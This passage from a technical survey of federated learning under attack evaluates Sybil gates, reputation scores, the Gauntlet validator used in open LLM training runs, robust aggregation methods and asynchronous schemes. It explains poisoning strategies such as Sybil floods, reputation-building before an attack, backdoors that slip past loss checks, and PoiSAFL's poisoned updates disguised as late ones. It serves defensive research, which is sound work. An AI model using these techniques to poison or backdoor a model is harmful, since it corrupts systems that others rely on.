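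FoolsGold did well in the table because Sybils trained towards the same false goal resemble each other. It failed when five Sybils each added their own noise to a common random vector. The Sybils were then less similar to one another than the honest hospitals were, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. By round 26 the Sybils had all the weight, and AUC fell to 0.464. Fung and colleagues assumed that Sybils would resemble each other more than honest clients do, but the reverse could happen wherever honest clients have much in common.

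Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the gate's result was certain in advance, because a system that discards every Sybil update trains as if there were no Sybils. The experiment mainly shows that the software works, since it rejected all 15,785 Sybil submissions during training and lost only 3 of 31,500 honest ones.

The gate did not protect against admitted hospitals that turned malicious. With plain averaging behind the gate, the average AUC over three runs fell to 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, though two of the three runs were almost unharmed. It fell to 0.411 when the two largest hospitals did so. These hospitals had the most data and therefore the most weight. With the median behind the gate, AUC stayed at 0.893 or above in both cases, so Tertulino and colleagues recommend using the gate and the median together.

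That recommendation relies on every hospital taking part, because a credential limits the attackers' share of enrolled clients but not their share of the clients in a given round. Two malicious hospitals are a minority of ten, but if only three random hospitals were online, both would be among them one time in 15 and could control the median.

The gate recorded each submission on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single hospital controls. This would cost about $28 per round on the main Ethereum network or $0.14 on a network built on top of it. If the hospitals trust one operator, ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils just as well, at almost no cost.

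### Reputation when clients can leave and return

A server that cannot check identities can still judge clients by their past updates. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* does this without a central server. Each node has a score

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ counts its good updates and $\beta$ its bad ones. Both start at 1, so a newcomer scores 0.5. At least three other nodes test whether an update improves accuracy on a public set of images, and a majority vote decides whether it was good. With each new result, the old counts shrink by 5%. The score affects which nodes the system selects, how much weight their updates get, and how much their votes count when the nodes decide whether to accept the new model.

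In a run where a fifth of nodes were unreliable, honest nodes' scores settled above 0.85 and unreliable nodes' scores below 0.40 after about 50 rounds. A discredited node could therefore improve its score by rejoining as a newcomer. Jia and colleagues make new identities wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate a round or join the most important votes, but newcomers can still train. A newcomer's update has 59% of the weight of an update from a node scoring 0.85 with the same amount of data, which is little protection against an attacker who creates many new identities. A lower starting score would make rejoining less attractive but would also give honest newcomers less influence.

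Attackers can also earn a good score before attacking, as in the on-off attack described earlier. Under the formula, five good updates in a row raise a newcomer's score to 0.87. A node with a long perfect record can send 13 bad updates before its score falls to about 0.5, even if the evaluators catch every one. An attacker needs only one round to replace the model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed this strategy.

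Honest clients that are rarely available struggle to qualify for sensitive operations, because the system excludes nodes with little history. By the formula, a node needs 12 results to qualify, which would take about 1,200 rounds for a client that takes part in 1% of them. Nodes that leave also lose their scores unless they return within 100 cycles. If a cycle is one training round, which took at most 32 seconds, 100 cycles last less than an hour, and the system would treat a phone that joins only while charging at night as new each night.

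In the main reported result, 91.9% of rounds succeeded when reputation helped select participants, compared with 71.8% under random selection. A round counts as successful if it finishes on time with enough updates, the nodes vote to accept the result, and accuracy on the public images does not fall. The success rate therefore measures how often training makes acceptable progress, not how accurate the final model is or whether it contains a backdoor. In this test, 20% of the candidates were unreliable nodes that each had a 40% chance of sending an incorrect update, but they were not strategic attackers.

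Reputation kept its advantage when 10% of nodes came and went every minute, with a success rate above 89%, compared with 64.2% for random selection. These nodes kept their identities, so the test does not cover attackers who return under new names. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. With 20% of nodes reversing their updates, the model reached 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for the best decentralised alternative. Most of the figures come from single runs, and Jia and colleagues do not treat a gap of this size as significant.

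In a separate test, Jia and colleagues added 300 Sybils to 1,000 honest nodes. The vote on a new model was correct 84.2% of the time with reputation, 62.8% with the five-second puzzle, and 47.6% when votes depended on deposits. They describe the Sybils as 30% of the network, but 300 out of 1,300 is 23%.

### How an open training run chooses its peers

The 1.2-billion-parameter run in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and the larger *Covenant-72B* run both use a scoring system called Gauntlet. Anyone can register as a peer. Peers train on their assigned text and upload their updates within a short time window, and a validator then decides which updates count.

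The validator first runs checks that take little compute on many peers. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the peer's copy of the model must match the current one. Each failure multiplies part of the peer's score by 0.75, so five in a row cut that part to about 24% of its previous value.

A test that needs more computation covers only a few peers per round, five in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. The validator applies one peer's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of text. These measurements vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the peers. It then combines the rankings over time with a rating system like those used for competitive games.

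The validator also checks whether the update helps more on the peer's assigned text than on other text. A peer that copied someone else's update, or sent the same one under several names, should show no such difference. In each round of the smaller run, only the 15 highest-scoring peers counted, all with equal weight. A peer that fell out of the top 15 lost its influence at once but could stay registered and try to return.

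In effect, Gauntlet requires each identity to do useful training work every round. It also pays peers in proportion to the square of their scores. If scores grew in line with computing power, one peer with ten processors would earn ten times as much as ten peers with one each combined. This discourages people who want the money from splitting into Sybils, but not an attacker who cares only about the model. Eight of the top 15 peers would be a majority. Running that many would be expensive in *Covenant-72B* because of the hardware each peer needs, but the attacker could earn rewards by training honestly until the attack.

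The designers acknowledge that the scores can miss malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can affect the model before the peer's score falls. To limit the damage, the smaller run scaled all updates to equal length, and *Covenant-72B* scaled them relative to the median length. This stops one peer from dominating a round, but it would not stop a malicious majority. A backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged would probably pass the validator's test.

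Control of the run was less open than admission to it. In the smaller run, the validator with the largest deposit chose the list of top peers. Open admission also made the number of available peers unpredictable. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more peers active than they needed so that they could quickly replace any that dropped out, but participation was still so low that they had to extend the training schedule.

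Gauntlet can check this work because the validator has the text that it assigns. A federated server cannot do the same because it does not have its clients' data. It could test updates on public data, as *OpenCLAW-Nexus* does, but then it would favour clients whose data resembles the test set. In the example with groups A and B, suppose four-fifths of the test data comes from group A and the model is at 0.2. That value minimises the loss on this test set, so any move raises the measured loss. Group B's updates are four times as long as group A's and would raise the loss 16 times as much. Group B's clients would rank last, and a rule that keeps only the top scorers would drop them all.

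## Training methods that tolerate attacker-majority rounds

Admission controls and fair lotteries make attacker-majority rounds rarer, but an open system cannot rule them out, so the server also needs a training method that tolerates them. Most defences were not designed for such rounds. Maric and Abbas point out that the classical guarantees assume the same limits on participants and attackers in every round, while the usual methods for partial participation assume no attackers.

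A server can limit how much any one round changes the model, store and keep counting what each absent client last sent, or test updates on data it trusts. Each approach has a published method with a proof, but each proof relies on assumptions that an open system may not meet.

### Limiting what one round can change

Clipping updates to a fixed maximum length limits the damage attackers can do, but no single limit suits all of training. Honest gradients are long at the start and short near the end, so a limit that leaves the early ones intact later lets attackers send updates much longer than the honest ones. In Malinovsky and colleagues' method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, clients instead send the change in their gradient since the last step, which shrinks as the model converges.

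The server keeps a running estimate $g_t$ of the average honest gradient. An ordinary round has five steps:

1. The server moves the model from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma g_t$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
2. It selects a few clients uniformly at random.
3. Each selected client takes a batch of its own examples, computes the gradient on that batch at both $w_{t+1}$ and $w_t$, and sends the difference.
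4. The server clips every difference to the length $\lambda = 2L\,\|w_{t+1} - w_t\|$, because an attacker would ignore an instruction to do so.
5. It combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to $g_t$, which gives $g_{t+1}$.

Gradients at two points differ by at most the constant $L$ times the distance between the points, so an honest client's gradient difference is at most half the limit.

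For example, suppose a model has one parameter and the loss $w^2/2$, for which $L = 1$. The model is at 1, the estimate $g_t$ is correctly 1, and the step size is 0.1. The model moves to 0.9, and honest clients send −0.1, which lowers the estimate to 0.9. If every participant is an attacker, they can send −1,000,000 or +1,000,000, but the server clips these values to −0.2 or +0.2. The estimate then ends up between 0.8 and 1.2, so the next step may be too short or too long but still goes in the right direction. Near the end of training, the steps are shorter, so the clipping limit is smaller too.

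### Why the method still needs large rounds

Ordinary rounds do not correct an error in the gradient estimate. Suppose attackers raise the estimate to 1.2 when the true gradient is 0.9. Honest clients then send correct gradient differences, but adding these to the estimate leaves it 0.3 too high. Training stops when the estimate reaches zero, at which point the true gradient is −0.3 instead of 0, its value at the optimum.

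Errors can also compound. In the example, each all-attacker round can lengthen the estimate by 20%. A longer estimate causes a longer step, which raises the next limit. After ten such rounds in a row, the estimate could be more than six times its original length.

The server therefore holds a large round with a small probability $p$. Participants send their full gradients, computed on all their data, and the server uses them to replace its old estimate. It does not clip these gradients, so attackers must not have a majority in a large round. The server ensures this by selecting enough clients that, even if every attacker took part, their share would stay within what its robust rule tolerates. If the rule tolerates 40% and there are 200 attackers, as in the running example, a large round needs 500 participants instead of ten.

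Full gradients also require a lot of computation. A client with 5,000 examples and batches of 50 has to process 100 batches to compute one. Malinovsky and colleagues suggest making large rounds rare enough that they do not account for most of the average work per round. But errors then last longer, so the proof requires shorter steps. With 20 clients, five of them attackers, four participants in each ordinary round, and a large round every five rounds on average, the theorem's formula allows a step size of at most about 1% of $1/L$. At that step size, an all-attacker round can lengthen the estimate by only about 2%, or by a fixed multiple of that for some robust rules.

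The proof holds even if each ordinary round has a single participant, who may be an attacker. It does require that attackers make up less than half of all clients, that the server know an upper limit on their share, and that the server select participants uniformly from all clients. If clients have different data, some error remains however long training lasts.

Uniform selection is the condition an open system is most likely to break. In the running example, when only 2% of honest clients are available, the server cannot assemble 500 participants. If it uses every available client instead, attackers have a majority in the only kind of round with no limit. Malinovsky and colleagues leave non-uniform participation for future work.

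### Tests of the clipping method

The main test used a simple classifier with a convex loss, trained across 20 clients, five of them attackers. Four clients took part in each ordinary round, and every client had access to the whole data set. The attackers behaved honestly unless they had a majority in a round, when they pushed the model back towards its starting point.

When four participants are selected at random, at least three are attackers in only 3.2% of rounds. Those rounds were enough to keep the version without clipping stuck at its starting point, while the version with clipping converged to the exact solution. The clipped version also needed less total computation than training with every participant in every round.

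The method's way of reducing gradient noise works poorly for neural networks, so Malinovsky and colleagues trained a digit recogniser using momentum instead, a running average of each client's recent gradients. The server clips the difference between each client's momentum and the previous round's result. This version has no proof, but in their tests no robust rule withstood the push-back attack without clipping, and clipping did not worsen results under the other attacks.

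### DeMoA: counting absent clients

Clipping limits the size of a bad change but lets an attacker majority choose its direction. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada try to keep attackers from ever supplying most of what the server combines. Their method, DeMoA, stores a momentum vector for every client and combines all the vectors with a robust rule in every round.

Suppose five of 25 clients are attackers, and a round has three participants, two of whom are attackers. The attackers would control a median of the three updates. DeMoA instead combines 25 vectors, three fresh and 22 stored, and only five of them come from attackers.

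A robust aggregation rule alone is not enough, because attackers can add a small push in the same direction every round, hidden within the random noise of honest gradients, and these pushes accumulate. Momentum averages gradients over time, which reduces the noise and makes the pushes harder to hide. More local training also helps in this way.

The server selects each client independently with probability $p$. Client $i$'s vector $m_i$ then changes as follows, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1:

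$$m_i^t = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha \nabla F_i(w_{t-1}) & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part} \\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The server applies the robust rule to all the vectors and moves the model a small step in the direction opposite to the result. In practice, each participant computes its gradient on a random batch.

The discount $1-\alpha p$ applies to every client, present or absent. Averaged over the random selection, a client's vector becomes $(1-\alpha p)$ times its old value plus $\alpha p$ times the new gradient, which is the ordinary momentum update. A simpler rule with the same average, closer to MIFA, would leave absent clients' vectors unchanged and give participants $(1-\alpha)m_i + \alpha\nabla F_i$.

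### Does discounting reduce the noise?

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* justifies the discount by comparing how much random selection makes each vector vary. Ignoring batch noise, DeMoA's variance in one round is $\alpha^2 p(1-p)\|\nabla F_i\|^2$. The paper gives the simpler rule's variance as that plus $\alpha^2 p(1-p)\|m_i\|^2$, which would make DeMoA better in every case.

This comparison leaves out a term. Under the simpler rule, taking part changes a client's vector by $\alpha(\nabla F_i - m_i)$, so the variance is $\alpha^2 p(1-p)\|\nabla F_i - m_i\|^2$, which is small when the stored vector $m_i$ is close to the current gradient $\nabla F_i$.

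Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $p = 0.1$ and the stored value is 1. If the gradient is still 1, DeMoA gives a participant 1.45 and an absent client 0.95, while the simpler rule leaves both at 1. If the gradient has fallen to 0, DeMoA gives both 0.95, while the simpler rule gives the participant 0.5 and the absent client 1. Discounting therefore reduces the noise only when the stored vectors are badly out of date.

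Another benefit is that old vectors fade, including those of attackers who have left. With these settings, a stored vector loses half its length in about 14 rounds.

### What happened with 25 clients

The team tested DeMoA with 25 clients, five of them attackers, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. They used five attacks and four robust rules, and compared DeMoA with the momentum version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP and with two methods that apply the robust rule only to a round's participants.

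In tests on photographs with 10% participation, DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings. The two methods without protection collapsed in the first pass through the data, as expected, because attackers outnumber honest participants in about 7% of rounds. The clipping method usually stayed stable but was less accurate, and it sometimes failed completely when clients had different data.

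The digit test used 50% participation, and DeMoA again did best. The reported curves for the unprotected methods end at the third pass, when the first attacker-majority round occurred. Such a round would be unlikely that early. If each client is selected independently half of the time, attackers should outnumber honest participants only about once in 2,200 rounds, and three passes took about 90 rounds.

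These results used centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result and limits how far each vector can move it. The most successful version of DeMoA therefore combines this limit with stored information from absent clients.

DeMoA did poorly with some of the other rules, which were Krum, the median and a geometric median. The team attributes this to the participation rate and the share of attackers together exceeding the rule's breakdown point. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the method's main idea, since attackers own 20% of the stored vectors at any participation rate.

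The discount may be part of the reason. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, the settings listed for the experiments, honest clients' vectors would differ widely even if all had the same constant gradient, because some clients took part more recently than others. Under the update rule, the standard deviation of these vectors would be about 65% of their mean, and a spread that wide weakens any robust rule.

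### How far DeMoA's proof reaches

DeMoA's theorem covers any attack, including one designed against stored momentum, as long as the share of attackers $\delta$ is small enough:

$$\delta < \min\left(\frac{1}{2},\; \frac{1}{60\,c\,\big(B^2 + \alpha(1-p)\big)}\right)$$

Here $c$ describes the quality of the robust rule (lower is better), and $B$ again measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. To illustrate, the team sets $c = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and $B = 0$, which gives a limit of $1/(600(1-p))$. At 10% participation this is 0.19%, about a hundredth of the share they tested, so the theorem allows a single attacker only if there are more than 540 clients. In the running example, with ten participants out of 10,000 clients, it allows 16 attackers, not 200.

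*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* calls the condition mild because the limit does not fall to zero as participation does. A smaller $\alpha$ also relaxes the condition. But to cover 20% attackers at 10% participation, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.009, so each new gradient would barely change the stored vector. If $B$ is 1, the limit stays below 0.17% however small $\alpha$ is. Only experiments therefore support using DeMoA at 20% attackers, and the team has not tested attacks aimed specifically at the method's stored vectors.

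The proof also requires every client to take part in the first round, which is unrealistic when only 5% of them are available. Without that round, the stored vectors start at zero. A median over 10,000 of them would stay at zero until about half of the clients had taken part, which takes about 690 rounds at ten random participants per round.

Every client must also have the same chance of selection. If the server discounts at rate $p$ but client $k$ takes part at rate $p_k$, the client's vector averages $p_k/p$ times its gradient, which brings back participation bias. In the two-group example, with participation rates of 40% and 10% and a discount based on their average, group A's vectors are 1.6 times their proper length and group B's are 0.4 times. Under plain averaging, the model would again settle at 0.2 instead of 0.5. MIFA avoids this because it does not shrink old updates.

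DeMoA also needs clients to have lasting identities. A phone that returns under a new identity gets a second vector, and an attacker with enough Sybil identities can control most of the stored vectors. Google's phone system keeps no lasting identifiers, so it could not use DeMoA as it stands. The server must also see each client's vector, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. DeMoA needs the same storage as MIFA.

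If most honest clients stay away for a long time, their stored vectors still outnumber the attackers'. At first these vectors push the model in directions that may be out of date. As the stored vectors shrink, a median over all clients approaches zero, so training stalls instead of following the attackers.

### Bant: testing updates on trial data

A server with trusted data can reject a bad update even when most participants sent one like it. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, do this with a trial function $\hat f$, which is the model's average loss on a small set of examples held by the server. For each update $\Delta_i$, the server measures how much it would reduce that loss:

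$$\theta_i = \hat f(w) - \hat f(w + \Delta_i)$$

Updates that increase the loss have no effect in that round. For the rest, the server calculates a trust score from the current result and the client's previous score:

$$\omega_i^t = (1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{\max(\theta_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\theta_j, 0)}$$

It then multiplies each accepted update by its score and adds the results. The previous score matters because an honest update is based on a small batch and sometimes looks less useful than it is. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly scores change.

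In the earlier five-update example, three attackers sent −10 and two honest clients sent 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the model is at 0 and the trial loss is lowest at 1. Both honest updates reduce the loss by the same amount, and the attackers' updates increase it. If all five clients start with a score of 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, each honest client's score rises to 0.35. The model moves to 0.7, close to the minimum at 1.

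The proof requires at least one honest participant in every round, not a majority. In the running example with 1% of honest clients available, ten random participants would all be attackers in about one round in 58. The server could still reject any update that increased the trial loss, so such a round would not necessarily ruin the model. But the guaranteed rate of progress is lower when few participants are honest.

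The longer version of the paper, *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 500 trial images. It includes the variants AutoBant, which searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss, and SimBant, which scores clients by comparing predictions on the trial data. In the last column, attackers send −0.5 times the honest average, which reverses the overall average when they make up more than two-thirds of clients.

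| Method | No attack | 60% reverse their updates | 70% send −0.5 times the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 91.5% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Zeno | 91.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Bant | 86.4% | 84.6% | 72.5% |
| AutoBant | 90.6% | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| SimBant | 90.9% | 82.7% | 62.3% |

Zeno is an older method that also uses trial data, but it discards a fixed number of updates. It did badly partly because the team set that number too low for these attacks. In a test with heart recordings from five hospitals, three of which trained on false labels, Zeno scored 0.014 when it discarded two updates and 0.950 when it discarded three, while Bant scored 0.956. The score combines how many sick and how many healthy patients the model identifies correctly, and 1 is perfect. Bant's main advantage over Zeno is therefore that the server does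 not have to guess the number of attackers.

When four of the five hospitals attacked in the heart test, Bant's score on that measure fell only slightly, from 0.953 to 0.946. But its F1 score, which also reflects how many of the model's alarms are correct, fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

Checking every update takes time. Without an attack, a round took 29 seconds with Bant and 18 with plain averaging. With 100 clients instead of ten, accuracy occasionally dipped and training was slower.

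All the attacks in these tests aimed to reduce ordinary accuracy. A trial set of normal images cannot reveal a backdoor that works only with a hidden trigger. If an attacker's update plants a backdoor and also reduces the trial loss, Bant will give the attacker trust, and a majority of attackers could receive most of the total trust.

### Where the trial data would come from

The source of the trial data is a bigger problem than the amount. Molodtsov and colleagues found that Bant and SimBant still worked with 100 images, although AutoBant failed with 100 and was unstable with up to 200. In the photograph tests, the trial images came from the same data set as the clients' images. The heart-recording test is better evidence that the method can work in practice, because its 100 trial records came from PTB-XL, a public collection from outside the five hospitals.

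Medicine is a favourable case because hospitals record heart data in a standard way and public collections exist. Keyboard text is harder to collect because it is private. A company could pay volunteers for samples, but they may not write like everyone else. If the company asked enrolled clients to donate data, the attacker could also contribute.

Some earlier methods assume that the server has a representative sample of all clients' data, which Molodtsov and colleagues call unrealistic. Their own proof assumes that clients' data are similar enough for one source to represent the rest. When that assumption is false, the trial data determines what the model learns. If four-fifths of the trial data came from group A, as in the earlier test-set example, Bant would keep the model at 0.2 even if both groups took part equally often.

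When clients held strongly skewed shares of the photographs, Bant's accuracy swung widely during training, while AutoBant and SimBant reached 85% to 88%. But the trial set covered the same ten kinds of image as the clients' data, whereas in practice a server may not know which groups its trial data leaves out.

### LiD-FL: keeping several candidate models

If the server has no trusted data, it can keep several models and have clients evaluate them. *LiD-FL*, by Liu, Shan and colleagues, does this with list-decodable learning, which Charikar and colleagues used for data that is mostly fake.

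The server stores a list of $q$ models. In each round, it picks one of them at random and sends it to one random client to train. It adds the result to the list, which now has $q+1$ models, and sends the list to all clients. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data, and the server drops the model with the fewest votes.

The list must be long enough that attackers cannot vote out the best model. If honest clients are a share $\gamma$ of the voters, the server must keep $q \ge \lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$ models. In the tests, 21 of 35 clients were attackers, so $\gamma$ was 0.4 and two models were enough. A new candidate makes three, and the model with the fewest of the 35 votes can have at most 11, so a model that all 14 honest clients vote for stays on the list.

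Training with this protection is slow. The theorem assumes progress only in rounds when the server picks the best model and an honest client to train it, which here could be as few as one in five. The voting also requires a lot of communication. In the running example, sending three 40-megabyte models to 10,000 clients would take 1.2 terabytes per round, or a third of that if clients keep copies of the older models.

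With 60% attackers, LiD-FL reached 71% to 73% accuracy on handwritten characters under all six attacks. The best of the four alternatives reached 78% when attackers sent random noise, but none exceeded 33% under the other five attacks. On photographs, LiD-FL stayed above 50% under those five attacks, while the alternatives stayed below 30%. These figures are for the best model on the final list. A server without data would have to let each client choose a model, because attackers could win a final vote.

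Liu and colleagues prove their result for bowl-shaped losses and clients with the same kind of data. If honest clients have different data, they may prefer different models and split their vote. For example, if the honest 40% split into two equal groups, each group has only 20% of the votes, and the server would need to keep five models to guarantee that both groups' preferred models are among them.

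$\gamma$ depends on which clients are available, because absent clients cannot vote. If 1% of honest clients are available in the running example, they are a third of the voters, and the server needs three models. If only ten honest clients are available, it needs 21. The server has to know a lower limit on the honest share in advance, and an attacker can use Sybil identities to push the real share below that limit. Honest votes also don't protect against a backdoor that leaves the validation loss low.

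### What each method needs

The last column of the table describes what would happen if attackers made up most of the available clients for days at a time. The entries for Bant and LiD-FL have some experimental support, since attackers were a majority of all clients throughout several tests. The entries for the other two methods follow from the update rules.

| Method | What the server stores | Identity and availability | Long attacker majority among available clients |
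|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP | The model and one gradient estimate | Attackers under half of enrolled clients, with a known upper limit; uniform selection from everyone; enough clients for large rounds | Fails, because errors build up and attackers can also control the large rounds |
| DeMoA | One vector per client | Lasting identities; a full first round; equal, independent selection | May stall without following the attackers, if honest clients own most stored vectors and the robust rule holds; outside the proof |
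| Bant | Trial data and one trust score per client | Recognisable clients; at least one honest participant per round | Can keep ordinary accuracy if the trial data is representative; a backdoor can get through |
| LiD-FL | Several models | A known lower limit on the honest share of voters; no flood of Sybil identities | Can keep one accurate model if the list is long enough and honest clients agree; a backdoor can get through |

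## Asynchronous training without fixed rounds

A round with a deadline gives the server a set of updates to compare, but it wastes the work of clients that finish late, as 22% of training sessions did in Google's 2019 logs. Asynchronous training has no deadline, so each client sends its update when ready, and the server uses it then or soon afterwards. This keeps slow devices in the training, but clients that send more updates gain influence, and attackers can send updates very quickly because they can skip the training.

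### Why designers drop the deadline

If a server waits for every selected client, each round takes as long as the slowest one, and a client that drops out stops the round. If the server invites extra clients and ignores the latecomers, it loses slow devices and clients with a lot of data. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) simulated the second approach on tweets and found that the clients with the most data were left out of the average, while the paper's asynchronous method included them.

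Large rounds also use clients inefficiently. In the same paper, going from 100 to 1,000 clients per round cut the number of rounds by less than half.

### Buffered training with FedBuff

FedBuff collects client updates in a buffer. When the buffer holds $K$ updates, the server averages them, changes the model and empties the buffer. Each of these steps takes the place of a round. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) describes how the server can keep the number of clients in training constant by giving a new task to another available client whenever one finishes. Nguyen and colleagues, who developed FedBuff, recommend $K = 10$, so the model changes after every ten updates even when 1,000 clients are training at once.

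On photographs of celebrities, with 1,000 clients training at once, FedBuff reached 90% accuracy after about 32,000 updates, while the best method with rounds needed 104,000. Much of this gain comes from changing the model more often. With $K$ raised to 1,000, FedBuff needed slightly more updates than the method with rounds but still finished sooner. It took 124 units of time (one unit is the average client's training time), compared with 446 for a server that waited for every client and 155 for one that invited 30% more clients than it needed.

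A buffer also makes secure aggregation possible, because it holds several updates to add together. But *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual masks may not cancel when clients in one buffer started from different versions of the model. FedBuff can instead keep the buffer inside a trusted execution environment, and the paper's own protocol needs no special hardware. Most of the defences below require the server to inspect individual updates, which neither option allows.

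### From the share of clients to the share of updates

Suppose 5 attackers and 95 honest clients take part, and each client gets a new model as soon as it has sent an update. Honest clients send one update an hour and attackers send ten. The attackers are 5% of the clients but supply 50 of the 145 updates, or 34%. If attackers are a share $q$ of the clients and each sends $r$ times as many updates as an honest client, their share of updates $u$ satisfies

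$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times r$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for unequal availability, and the attackers' advantages in availability and update rate multiply. In the running example, when 5% of honest clients are available, the 200 attackers are 29% of available clients. If each attacker also sends ten updates for every one that an available honest client sends, attackers supply 80% of the updates.

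When attackers supply 34% of the updates and all updates arrive in random order, attackers fill at least six of the ten places in about 9% of buffers. At 145 updates an hour, this happens more than once an hour. If they supplied only 5% of the updates, it would happen in 0.0003% of buffers.

FedBuff removes part of this advantage by choosing the next client at random, so finishing early does not earn a client another turn. But attackers can still choose when to send. If 50 of the 1,000 clients in training are attackers, they can hold back their updates and send them all at once, which fills five 10-update buffers in a row. Limiting each client to one update per buffer would not prevent this, because the updates come from 50 different clients. While the attackers wait, honest clients finish and the server replaces some of them with more attackers, so the number of waiting attackers grows.

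Some asynchronous systems apply each update as it arrives, without a buffer, so every malicious update is effectively a round with only attackers in it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) note in *Zeno++* that the server has nothing to compare such an update with, and that several in a row may come from one attacker.

### Staleness

An update's staleness is the number of times the server has changed the model since the client downloaded it. If 1,000 clients train at once and the server buffers ten updates before each change, about 1,000 other updates arrive while an average client trains, so the average staleness is about 100.

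FedBuff multiplies an update of staleness $\tau$ by $1/\sqrt{1+\tau}$, so an update that is three versions old gets half weight. This discount helps fast attackers. In the example with 5 attackers, suppose honest clients take an hour to train and attackers take six minutes. With a buffer of ten updates, honest updates are about 14 versions old and malicious ones are one or two. The discount raises the attackers' share of the total weight from 34% to about 57%.

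A stale update can harm the model even when it comes from an honest client. Suppose the loss is $w^2/2$ and training has moved $w$ from 1 to its best value, 0. A slow client that downloaded the model at $w = 1$ may send an update of −0.1, which would have helped at $w = 1$ but now moves $w$ away from 0. An attacker who kept the old model can send the same update on purpose. The server may know which version each client received, but it can't tell whether a client was slow or chose to wait. Attackers with many clients can also choose which old version to use.

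### PoiSAFL: poisoned models that resemble late ones

In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that exploits this ambiguity in semi-asynchronous training, where the server combines a batch of updates of different ages, as in FedBuff. In their tests, the server did this at fixed intervals, using whatever updates had arrived.

The attackers first train a model to give as many wrong answers as possible. They also use a reference model, which one malicious client trained as many rounds ago as the highest staleness in the system. Each malicious client then trains its own model partly to imitate the first model and partly to predict the correct labels, until its loss is at most 2.5 times the reference model's. Finally, it scales the parameters until its model is at most 80% as far from the current shared model as the reference model is. A server that accepts very late honest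 updates should therefore accept the malicious ones too.

The attackers do not know the server's defence or see honest clients' models, but they can observe how often clients take part. They are fast enough to upload in every round, so their updates always have the lowest staleness and a staleness discount does not reduce their weight.

In the main tests, attackers controlled 12 of 60 clients, and honest clients took between one and six intervals to train. Under these settings, attackers made up 20% of clients but supplied about 38% of updates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when all clients had similar data. Without an attack, accuracy was about 90% on clothing images and 77% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Sageflow is a defence that tests updates on trusted server data.

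| Defence | Clothing, PoiSAFL | Clothing, best of six other attacks | Photographs, PoiSAFL | Photographs, best of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 58.8 | 7.1 | 56.7 | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 18.1 |
| Clipping | 12.7 | 2.3 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| AFLGuard | 17.6 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| Sageflow | 28.2 | 0.9 | 17.2 | 1.1 |

The comparison exaggerates the value of the disguise. In the other attacks, malicious clients uploaded at their ordinary speeds, so they supplied a smaller share of the updates. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this weakened those attacks, but did not test them at PoiSAFL's upload rate. Against FLARE, a defence that compares one late layer of the models, several older attacks did more damage than PoiSAFL on photographs.

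They also report that PoiSAFL completely disrupted the model under every defence tested when attackers controlled a high share of clients, up to 40%. At 40%, attackers would supply about 62% of the updates, so defences that need a majority of updates to be honest would not have one.

A server might detect PoiSAFL's updates by comparing only updates of the same age, because those updates are recent but can be nearly as far from the current model as the oldest honest ones. Attackers could respond by delaying some uploads.

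### Weighting clients by their number of updates

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, argue that a limit on the share of malicious clients means little in asynchronous training. They instead assume that, at every point in training, attackers have sent less than half of all updates so far.

Their server keeps the latest vector from each client. An honest client's vector combines all its past gradients, with a correction for changes in the model, so its random error shrinks as the client sends more updates. The server therefore weights each vector by the number of updates its client has sent, then applies a weighted median or a similar rule. A client that sends a burst of updates still has only one vector, so it cannot fill a buffer, but the weight of its vector grows.

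They prove that the error shrinks towards zero with more training even under attack, which earlier asynchronous defences had not achieved. Without attackers, it shrinks at the best possible rate. The proof assumes a convex loss, limited variation in each client's delays, and the same data distribution for all clients.

In their experiments, weighted rules were consistently more accurate than unweighted ones. The comparison on photographs had 17 clients, 8 of them attackers, who sent 30% or 40% of the updates. These attackers were slower than the average client, so weighting reduced their influence from 47% to 30% or 40%. With the five fast attackers in the earlier example, weighting would instead raise the attackers' influence from 5% to 34%.

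### Checking updates against server data

A server with trusted data can judge each update on its own, as Bant does in synchronous training. In Zeno++, the server computes a gradient $v$ on its own data from time to time and rescales each client's gradient $g$ to the same length. It accepts the gradient if

$$\gamma \langle v, g\rangle - \rho\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

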